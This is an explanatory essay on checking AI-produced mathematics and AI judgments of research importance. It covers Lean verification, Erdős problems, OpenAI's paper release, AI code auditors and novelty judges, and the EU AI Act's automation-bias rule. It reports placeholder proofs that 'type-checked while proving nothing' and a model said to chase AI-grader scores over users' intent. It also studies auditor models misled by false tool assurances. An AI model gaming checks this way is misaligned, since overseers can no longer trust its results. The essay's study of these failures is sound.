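The person who checks that a formal statement has its intended meaning may have a lot to read. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably make the list of groups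 incomplete and the theorem therefore false, and Lean doesn't accept proofs of false theorems. But the proof doesn't protect against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

A proof can also have unnoticed gaps in what it assumes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated attempt to formalize a geometry result that needed number theory missing from Lean's libraries. The system filled the gap with placeholders that "type-checked while proving nothing". Another team completed a formalization by listing two deep theorems as unproved assumptions, which is fine as long as readers notice them.

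Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). This appeal is better than most because Lean's kernel is far more reliable than people at checking a million lines of logic. Even Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference in such cases. People go wrong when they also defer to the kernel on the theorem's meaning or importance.

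### An AI agent and 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed there as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, wrote its proofs in English and checked them with an AI verifier that also worked in English. Human mathematicians then graded the answers that passed this check.

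| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers the AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers human graders could settle | 200 |
| Technically correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| Seemingly new, at least in part | 5 |

The other 137 answers that the graders settled were fundamentally flawed, so a pass from the AI verifier was much weaker evidence of a correct proof than a pass from Lean. A perfect proof checker would have removed those 137 but kept the 63 answers with valid proofs, 50 of which solved a problem that Erdős had not intended.

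Most of these misreadings involved definitions. Aletheia did not have the site's list of conventions, so it sometimes used the wrong definition when a term, such as "convolution", had two standard ones. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition.

Feng and colleagues describe one such case, problem 75, in detail. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A stronger version of the problem is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. Yet any n of the graph's points must include some fixed fraction with no lines between them.

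Aletheia's solution starts with an ordered set. Each point of the graph is a pair (x, y) of elements with x before y, and lines join pairs of the form (x, y) and (y, z). To find points with no lines between them among any n points, we can toss a coin for each element and keep (x, y) only if x lands heads and y lands tails. No line can join two of the kept points, because y would have to be both tails and heads. Each point has a one in four chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and some outcome of the tosses must keep at least n/4.

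This part of the argument works for ordered sets of any size. To make sure that the graph needs ℵ₁ colours, however, the proof uses a set with 2^ℵ₁ elements, which gives the graph 2^ℵ₁ points, more than ℵ₁. The question on the website set no limit on the number of points. The intended question allowed only ℵ₁, so the graph is too big to answer it. (Feng and colleagues also had to repair a step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, and found that the solution was already essentially in a 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote.)

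The website had accurately copied problem 75 from a paper in which Erdős misstated it. A faithful translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake, and Lean would have verified a correct proof of the wrong statement. Formalization helps with ambiguous terms, because someone has to choose a definition and others can see it.

The high share of misread problems is less surprising given how many problems Aletheia tried. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 700 had a reading that made them easy, and that Aletheia solved 50 of those and about 13 (2%) of the other 640. Fewer than one problem in ten would have an easy reading, but these would supply about four out of five correct answers. A strong solver working on a long list of hard problems is likely to first solve the ones whose wording mistakenly allows an easy reading.

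### Old answers and easy problems

Of the 13 problems that Aletheia solved as intended, eight already had answers in the literature. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of these and produced its own solutions to the other three, for which people later discovered earlier solutions. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

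Aletheia's seemingly new results were full solutions to two problems and partial solutions to three. The count had been as high as nine before Feng and colleagues searched the literature more thoroughly and consulted outside experts. Searching the literature and working out what each problem meant took longer than checking the proofs.

Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of the five results was enough for a research paper by itself and that some were about as hard as exercises for graduate students. The best result, on problem 1051, was of mild interest to other mathematicians and later led to a paper that generalized it. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had discovered all of the new solutions years earlier but had not thought them worth publishing.

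Readers can therefore infer little about a problem's difficulty from its presence on the list. Terence Tao, who started a public wiki to track AI work on Erdős problems, warns there that their difficulty varies by orders of magnitude. Some are famous and extremely hard, while many others have had almost no attention and may be easy for current AI tools. It is hard to tell which are which without an expert's review of the literature. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues prominently reported their full counts, including the failures. They add that reporting only successes leaves out the time people spend checking wrong or redundant answers.

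In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's famous conjectures using methods from algebraic number theory. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured an upper limit. Park reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it. The headline "AI solves an Erdős problem" is accurate for this result, but also for one that a graduate student could have managed.

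Bloom has since helped to separate the two kinds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 significant problems, already stated in Lean, that Bloom chose while they were still open. An AI system that proves one of them will have solved a problem that an expert had already judged important.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased AI model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean certificate.

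Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that people had still not done this systematically. Buzzard had no reason to expect the checks to fail, but for many of the papers nobody had done them.

Some of the Lean code was never meant to cover the paper's main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who sees that the paper comes with Lean code could wrongly conclude that Lean has verified the conjecture.

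The papers without Lean code were less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen papers within days. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI agent for checking proofs in English found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints in one comparison, though a mistake in a proof doesn't necessarily make the theorem false.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 for which it published results are about 9% of the total. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether the 372 are typical of open problems in their fields or just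 the ones that suited the model.

The release also included 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. AI systems had ranked the list, so its value as a measure of importance depends on how well they can judge research. Kevin Carlson had warned on the Category Theory Zulip (2025), a discussion forum, that importance is much harder to verify than correctness and that language models tend to overstate it wildly.

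Mathematicians' reactions are better evidence. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, saw almost all the major open problems in the field in that part of the list. Wilton cared a lot about at least a dozen of the problems but expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Both judged the problems important before knowing whether the proofs were right, which is possible because a question's importance doesn't depend on who answers it.

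For some results, importance was clearer than correctness. One paper concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. This was among the biggest open questions in the release, but Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new papers from OpenAI that nobody had confirmed.

### A machine-checked theorem about prime numbers

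The quasi-Riemann result was both machine-checked and clearly important. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all have real part exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of this strip.

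OpenAI's proof excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, every one below 1/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the error there is at most about 10³⁵. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the exponent falls to 1/2 and the error to about 10²⁰.

The formal statement has only nine lines and takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review carefully, so there were few places where a mistake in the statement could have gone unnoticed. Someone outside OpenAI also repeated the check.

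Mathematicians cared about the result for other reasons. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that it had seemed like "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself.

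Leech and colleagues rated the result on several scales, and it did well on only some of them. Because of the result, many theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and four other papers in the release cite it. But they found no practical use for it, and they quote a view that the proof contains little that is original. The result was judged important mainly because of what other mathematicians can now prove.

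On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with its Claude model, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after answering all four of Buzzard's questions.

The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which deals with the worry about bugs in Lean. The checks took about a day, so many of the October papers probably lack similar ones because of inattention more than any technical obstacle.

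The new theorem made the October bound on the zeta function's zeros redundant, because if every zero has real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. The October result also covered a wider family of functions, but Liu notes that Alpöge's method extends to those too. The October theorem is still true and its certificate is still valid, but the theorem lost most of its importance as a statement in about six weeks. Its methods may still be useful.

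Mathematicians will need much longer to assess the methods in the November proof. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain the proof. Alpöge released no full paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The theorem matters immediately because so much number theory assumes it, but the value of the proof's ideas depends on what people can learn from them.

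### Discounting a result because a machine produced it

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a result as unimportant because a machine produced it. On the day of the October release, Wu noticed some mathematicians playing down the problems that OpenAI's model had solved in their own fields. They may have been right about some of them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether such a judgment is considered or defensive.

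It helps to ask what the same people would have thought of the result if a colleague had proved it. When Gowers and Kontorovich made this comparison, their assessment rose or at least stayed high. The same comparison lowered the assessment of the Erdős results from January. Feng and colleagues argue that many of those solutions were so simple that nobody would have noticed them if humans had found them.

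Knowing when experts formed an opinion also helps in judging it. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, in three or more dimensions. According to Liu, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. That view is a good reason to consider the new result less important than the conjecture's fame suggests if experts held it before July, but it looks more like an excuse if they adopted it afterwards.

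Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, was unimpressed by OpenAI's set theory paper on the Partition Principle and did not intend to read the Lean proof. A set theorist's low opinion of a set theory paper isn't evidence of bias. Distrust of AI-written Lean code is a separate objection, which others can answer by working through Buzzard's questions, whatever they think of the theorem.

A deeper objection is that mathematical importance comes from the community, so the community may revise it. Wilton wrote of open problems, "The value they have is the value we have given them." *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) develops this idea. Most theorems have no direct application, so on this view their significance is the value people assign to them. If someone discovered how to make gold cheaply, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they lowered its price.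 Likewise, mathematicians should be free to value proofs differently once machines can produce them on demand.

Braverman is right that a valid proof used to be a better sign of importance than it is now. A hard proof could take years, so few people would attempt one for a question they thought pointless. A proof was therefore indirect evidence that someone competent thought the question was worth the effort. A proof from an AI system that tries 4,000 problems at three hours each is much weaker evidence of this, even if it is correct.

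The comparison with gold has a limit, because a fall in the price of gold would not reduce how much of it an electronics company needs. Liu expects that work machines can do easily will eventually lose its value to mathematicians. That may well happen to the work of proving routine theorems, and a mathematician may deserve less credit for doing it, but the theorems would be no less useful to people who rely on them to prove or understand other things.

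Mathematicians had also treated many of the problems in the October release as major long before any machine solved them. Wu recognised nearly all the main open problems of a field without needing an AI ranking. If the value of these problems came from the community, the community had already assigned it. Mathematicians can still change their minds, but they need a reason that would also apply if a person had found the proof.

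One reason might be that a problem is valuable partly because it is open. Wilton says that open problems give mathematicians structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and a problem stops serving these purposes once someone solves it. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, replies to this kind of concern in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but argues against keeping problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. Even if Wilton is right about the loss, it is a reason to regret how the answers arrived, and the answers may still matter as much as people expected.

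## AI systems as reviewers of results

Mathematicians expected to need months to digest the papers OpenAI released in October, and few organisations have enough experts to review everything their AI systems produce. One option is to have another AI system review the results. It can read each one in full without getting bored or interrupted, which removes some causes of automation bias. But language models also defer to other tools, and so far they have been unreliable at judging whether a result matters.

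### Code auditors that accept a tool's assurances

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that audit code for security flaws. Some developers give such a model notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. These notes can contain an assurance that the code makes a necessary safety check, or an alarm that the check is missing.

Liu and Gao took pairs of functions, which are short pieces of a program, from a dataset of real software. Each pair had a function with a known flaw and the version its developers had repaired. A model classified each function as vulnerable or safe, sometimes with true notes and sometimes with false notes about the same lines. In the false notes, the model was assured that a flawed function contained the missing check, or warned that a repaired function lacked the new one. The model always received the whole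 function, so it could have caught either kind of false note by reading the code.

In the experiment, 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies performed 16,572 audits. Nine of the configurations did not use extended reasoning. These are the results for the four configurations that Liu and Gao tested first.

| Model | Flawed functions caught, true notes | Flawed functions caught, false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarms |
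|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flawed functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with them. The drop in detection was slightly larger for deepseek-v4-pro but is based on only 29 functions. The other two models labeled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, and the assurances hardly affected them. Liu and Gao later tested seven other models, and false assurances lowered the share of flaws caught by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them.

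False alarms never significantly lowered a model's accuracy and often raised it. An alarm directs the model to a particular operation, where it tends to find the supposedly missing check. The models' written answers also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

Comparing accuracy can hide deference, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable can't become much more suspicious. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards the note's own claim, compared with true notes:

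A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

A is positive if false assurances move verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do. For deepseek-chat, assuming that every answer contained a verdict, A = (0.36 − 0.25) − (0.21 − 0.33) = 0.23, where the first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers repaired ones. Before running the seven further models, Liu and Gao predicted that the average A across those models would be positive, and it was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

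A positive value of A doesn't prove that assurances misled a model. False assurances slightly improved deepseek-flash's verdicts, but its A is still about 0.14 because false alarms improved them even more. The drops in detection are better evidence of deference, and they occurred in only some of the models.

An AI reviewer may be especially unlikely to question a "passed" mark on a result, because the mark is a kind of assurance. People may have a different weakness, since participants in Skitka's written scenarios tended to favour whichever source called for action.

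The assurances in this experiment were false, but a model can also conclude too much from true notes. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat classified both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with true notes. When Liu and Gao presented the same facts as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it called more functions safe once it had completed the list. Thirty pairs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the model made the same mistake as a person who assumes that a figure answers the fund's question because it meets the fund's criteria.

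### Separate verification of each note

Instructions to be careful did not reliably help. Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting notes, and the most promising instruction among them reworded assurances as claims for the model to verify. It raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the original functions, but the gain did not reappear on new ones. The word "Verify" also made no difference to the students in Skitka's study.

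Asking deepseek-chat to reconsider its verdict based on the analyser's concerns didn't help in the preliminary test. It got 9 of the 30 pairs right, and five of the seven verdicts it changed became false alarms about repaired functions.

A separate verification step worked better. Liu and Gao had a model check each note against the code, one note per request, and then showed the auditing model which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and may have been due to chance.

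The step probably helps because a model can't classify a note without considering whether it is true, whereas it can classify a whole function without testing the notes. However, the step gives the auditing model one more output to defer to. It also can only remove false notes, so it would not have prevented the errors with the checklist, where the notes were true.

Liu and Gao tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and they showed each function without the rest of its program. The results are a reason to test an AI reviewer for deference before using it, but they don't show how often the strongest current models would make the same mistakes.

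### AI ratings of scientific ideas

A note about a line of code is either true or false, but researchers can seldom look up whether a result is important. They therefore usually test AI judgments of importance by comparing them with those of experts.

In the largest comparison, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had written about the questions in their papers. The 6,749 scientists who responded returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

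The researchers then gave three AI judges the same instructions and rating scale. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. At a correlation of 0.35, the AI ratings account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

The AI ratings also clustered in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged the judges to use extreme scores, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33. If most ideas get a 6 or a 7, someone who sees a 7 learns very little about the idea. In another test, the judges did no better than chance at identifying which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel.

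These judges used models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research), which are well behind the best current ones. Their ratings came nearest to the scientists' on how likely a hypothesis was to be true, which is the criterion closest to correctness.

None of the criteria is the same as importance. Willingness to adopt an idea may be the closest, but scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with the scientists would reproduce this preference.

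### Small changes to the prompt

The wording of the instructions an organisation gives an AI judge can matter more than the idea being judged. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on ideas submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One set of pairs matched novel papers with unoriginal ones. Most reviewers had praised the originality of the novel papers and none had disputed it, while the reverse was true of the unoriginal papers. The novel papers also had ratings in the top tenth of their research area, and the unoriginal ones had ratings in the bottom tenth. A second set matched the novel papers with ideas generated by a simple AI prompt.

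In one variation, the prompt stated that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, without indicating which was which. Adding this sentence could change a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, sometimes to below chance. Ties counted as errors, so part of the shift in accuracy may come from judges becoming more or less likely to call a tie. Even so, a ranking that changes this much because of one sentence about reviewers is unreliable.

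Removing the standard prompt's warning not to credit trivial contributions helped some AI judges and hurt others. For judges given one idea at a time, Sternlicht and colleagues calculated a score out of 100, with equal weight on recognising novel and unoriginal ideas. Without the warning, Claude Opus 4.6's score on human-written ideas fell from 80.5 to 73.9, while GPT-5.4's rose from 66.6 to 76.6. An organisation that tuned its prompt on one model could therefore get worse results by switching to another.

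More reasoning and access to related papers helped little overall. GPT-5.4 did better with less reasoning, scoring 72.6. Two systems designed specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a prompt.

AI judges may also be too generous to AI-written work. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers and had language models write alternatives based on the same earlier literature. AI judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and preferred them to the papers' own questions, especially when they saw the two side by side. Human experts preferred the papers' questions.

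The scoring favoured the models because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from the paper. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, one of the generated questions would rank first in five out of six comparisons by chance. The disagreement with the experts is therefore more informative than the AI judges' preference alone.

The experts noticed that many generated questions were narrow or stayed too close to one earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues explicitly had AI judges rate narrowness, the results agreed better with the experts, but people first had to notice that this criterion was missing.

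### TASTE and its rerun

Novelty is only part of importance, since a new question may not be worth answering. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested something closer to importance in *TASTE* by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and gave one proposal at least two points more than the other. The model has to identify the proposal that this researcher preferred.

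The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The 77% estimate uses scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one whose preference counted. Anthropic also gives a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was at the upper edge of this range, and the other 18 models were within it. When 19 models take the same test, one of them could well reach 60% by luck. However, Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time, so luck may not be the whole explanation.

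In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's opinion, but it fits Wang's result. Evidently, a model can be good at solving problems without being good at predicting which ones experts want solved.

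One of the models' errors on TASTE resembles the confusion between meeting declared criteria and being important. The task was to judge whether the proposed research was worth doing. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told both human and AI judges not to focus on how well it did so, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. That is about three pairs, but the models also cited the question in their written justifications in 42% of such cases.

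The order of the two proposals also affected the probability a model gave that researchers would prefer one of them. Swapping the proposals could change that probability by as much as 25 points.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. Ten minutes is short for deciding whether months of research would be worthwhile. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more, and some of the preferences the test counts as correct might have changed.

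Another approach is to judge research by what happens after publication. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they accumulate citations, and tests whether models can predict the ranking. This doesn't require a panel of experts, but it favours methods that many other papers can use. A paper that led a field to abandon a popular idea might be more important but get fewer citations.

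### An importance score as another check

Suppose the investment fund adds an AI system that rates the importance of each approved figure from 1 to 10, and the fund includes every figure rated 7 or higher in the quarterly report. The fund now has one more declared criterion, a rating of at least 7. A program can prove that a figure was rated 7.4, but this doesn't show that the figure would change any decision.

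The analyst is arguably worse off than before. A careful colleague could point out that the green tick covered only units and years. Now a column is headed "importance", so reading the number as a judgment of importance looks like following the instructions. The rating may also ignore the fund's rule against holding shares in retailers, unless someone told the AI system about it.

None of these studies tested whether people defer to AI importance scores, but there are reasons to expect it. The fact-checkers in an earlier experiment spent much less time on a statement when the AI was confident about it. An importance score is also harder to check than a factual claim, because the analyst can't look up the answer.

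Low scores could do more damage than high ones. Readers of the report can question a figure that shouldn't be there, but nobody sees the figures the system left out. If one of those figures mattered, the fund makes an omission error that no record of the analyst's work will show.

An AI importance score that correlates only weakly with experts' ratings can still help someone decide what to read first. Suppose the correlation is 0.35 and both the scores and the ratings follow a bell curve. Out of 1,000 results, the 100 with the highest AI scores would include about 24 of the experts' top 100, compared with 10 in a random selection. But someone who read only those 100 would miss about 76 of the experts' top 100.

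The score also can't rank a result that nobody produced. Every language model in Bao and colleagues' study proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than scientists did. A finding that an expensive treatment does nothing could save a health system a lot of money, but a pipeline in which AI systems both propose and rate the research might never produce it.

AI systems may also learn to produce whatever gets a high score. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user intended. If that is right, a score that worked well on human-written results could become less reliable once AI systems write results to score highly.

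### Better scores and human disagreement

Much of this evidence comes from general-purpose models not trained to judge research, and training can help. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' ratings. The biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of pairs, the more feasible one in 62%, and the more probable one in 67%. For the social science version, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%.

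Bao and colleagues also examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. This figure is loosely comparable with their trained model's results, because the reviewers assessed complete papers, while the scientists rated short hypotheses based on their own work. Still, it would be unreasonable to reject an AI judge because it disagrees with an expert about as often as another expert does.

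The researchers who created the *TASTE* preferences disagreed even more at first. Before discussion, their preferences at all levels of confidence matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident preferences after discussion. The final test also required a wide gap between the scores, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, a single researcher's preference may predict what other researchers think little better than an AI model's would.

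Sternlicht and colleagues also report some good results. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5 on human-written ideas and 88.9 on the set that included AI-generated ones. With a prompt tested on similar ideas, such a model could be good enough to remove obviously unoriginal work.

Disagreement among human reviewers is a weaker reason to rely on one AI score than it may seem. An editor who doubts one reviewer can ask two more, who will probably make somewhat different mistakes, and can ask all three for their reasons. Asking the same model again adds less. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked each judge about an idea once instead of three times, each judge's score changed by less than five points. In a simulation of a scientific field by Bao and colleagues, errors that studies share because they all use AI never average out, however many studies there are.

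AI systems are improving faster at other parts of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight tasks from AI research, each with a fixed budget of computing power. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power (estimated ratio 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert's.

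Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, but the test does not measure this. The experts and the models all received the same problems and did not have to decide whether those problems were worth solving.

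## The European Union's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require a person to oversee AI systems in some uses, however good AI reviewers become. The Act entered into force in August 2024. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14 appears to be the first provision in which EU lawmakers explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one they mentioned.

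Concern about automation bias predates the law. Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, quoted a warning that people often "rubber stamp" a computer's decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. The European Parliament later warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment, citing experiments. The final Act keeps the term "automation bias" but leaves out this explanation.

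### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The rule covers only high-risk AI systems. Some are products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose the law lists, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or asylum decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier report a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk. The investment fund's emissions tool would probably not be high-risk, because collecting companies' emissions figures is not one of the listed uses.

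In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission explains that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). A company therefore can't escape the rule just by having someone approve each output.

Systems that pose no significant risk can be exempt, and the company that makes the system decides whether it qualifies. The company has to document its reasoning and show it to authorities if they ask, but it doesn't need anyone's approval in advance. One condition for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision may end up determining it because of automation bias.

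The Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Under paragraph 4(b), providers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may trust the output too much or accept it without thinking.

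The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs of students, who watched the same instruments together, made as many errors as students working alone.

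The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. The article does not mention automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

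Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in early 2027 without ever having to comply, although AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Awareness of a bias and resistance to it

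One objection is that people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Knowing the right rule didn't protect the pilots in the fire-warning trial, and AI training didn't fully protect the doctors. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat paragraph 4(b) as a duty to notify, which they could meet by adding a few lines to the manual. They also point out that some measures, such as a lighter workload, may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

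The rule looks better when read with the rest of Article 14. Awareness is only one of several things the provider must make possible, and the article's first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is therefore the legal standard, and that a provider has to find out whether its warnings work. They reject the reading that a provider only has to enable awareness and isn't responsible for what overseers do with it, because that would make the word "effectively" meaningless. Their argument seems right, but no court has ruled on it.

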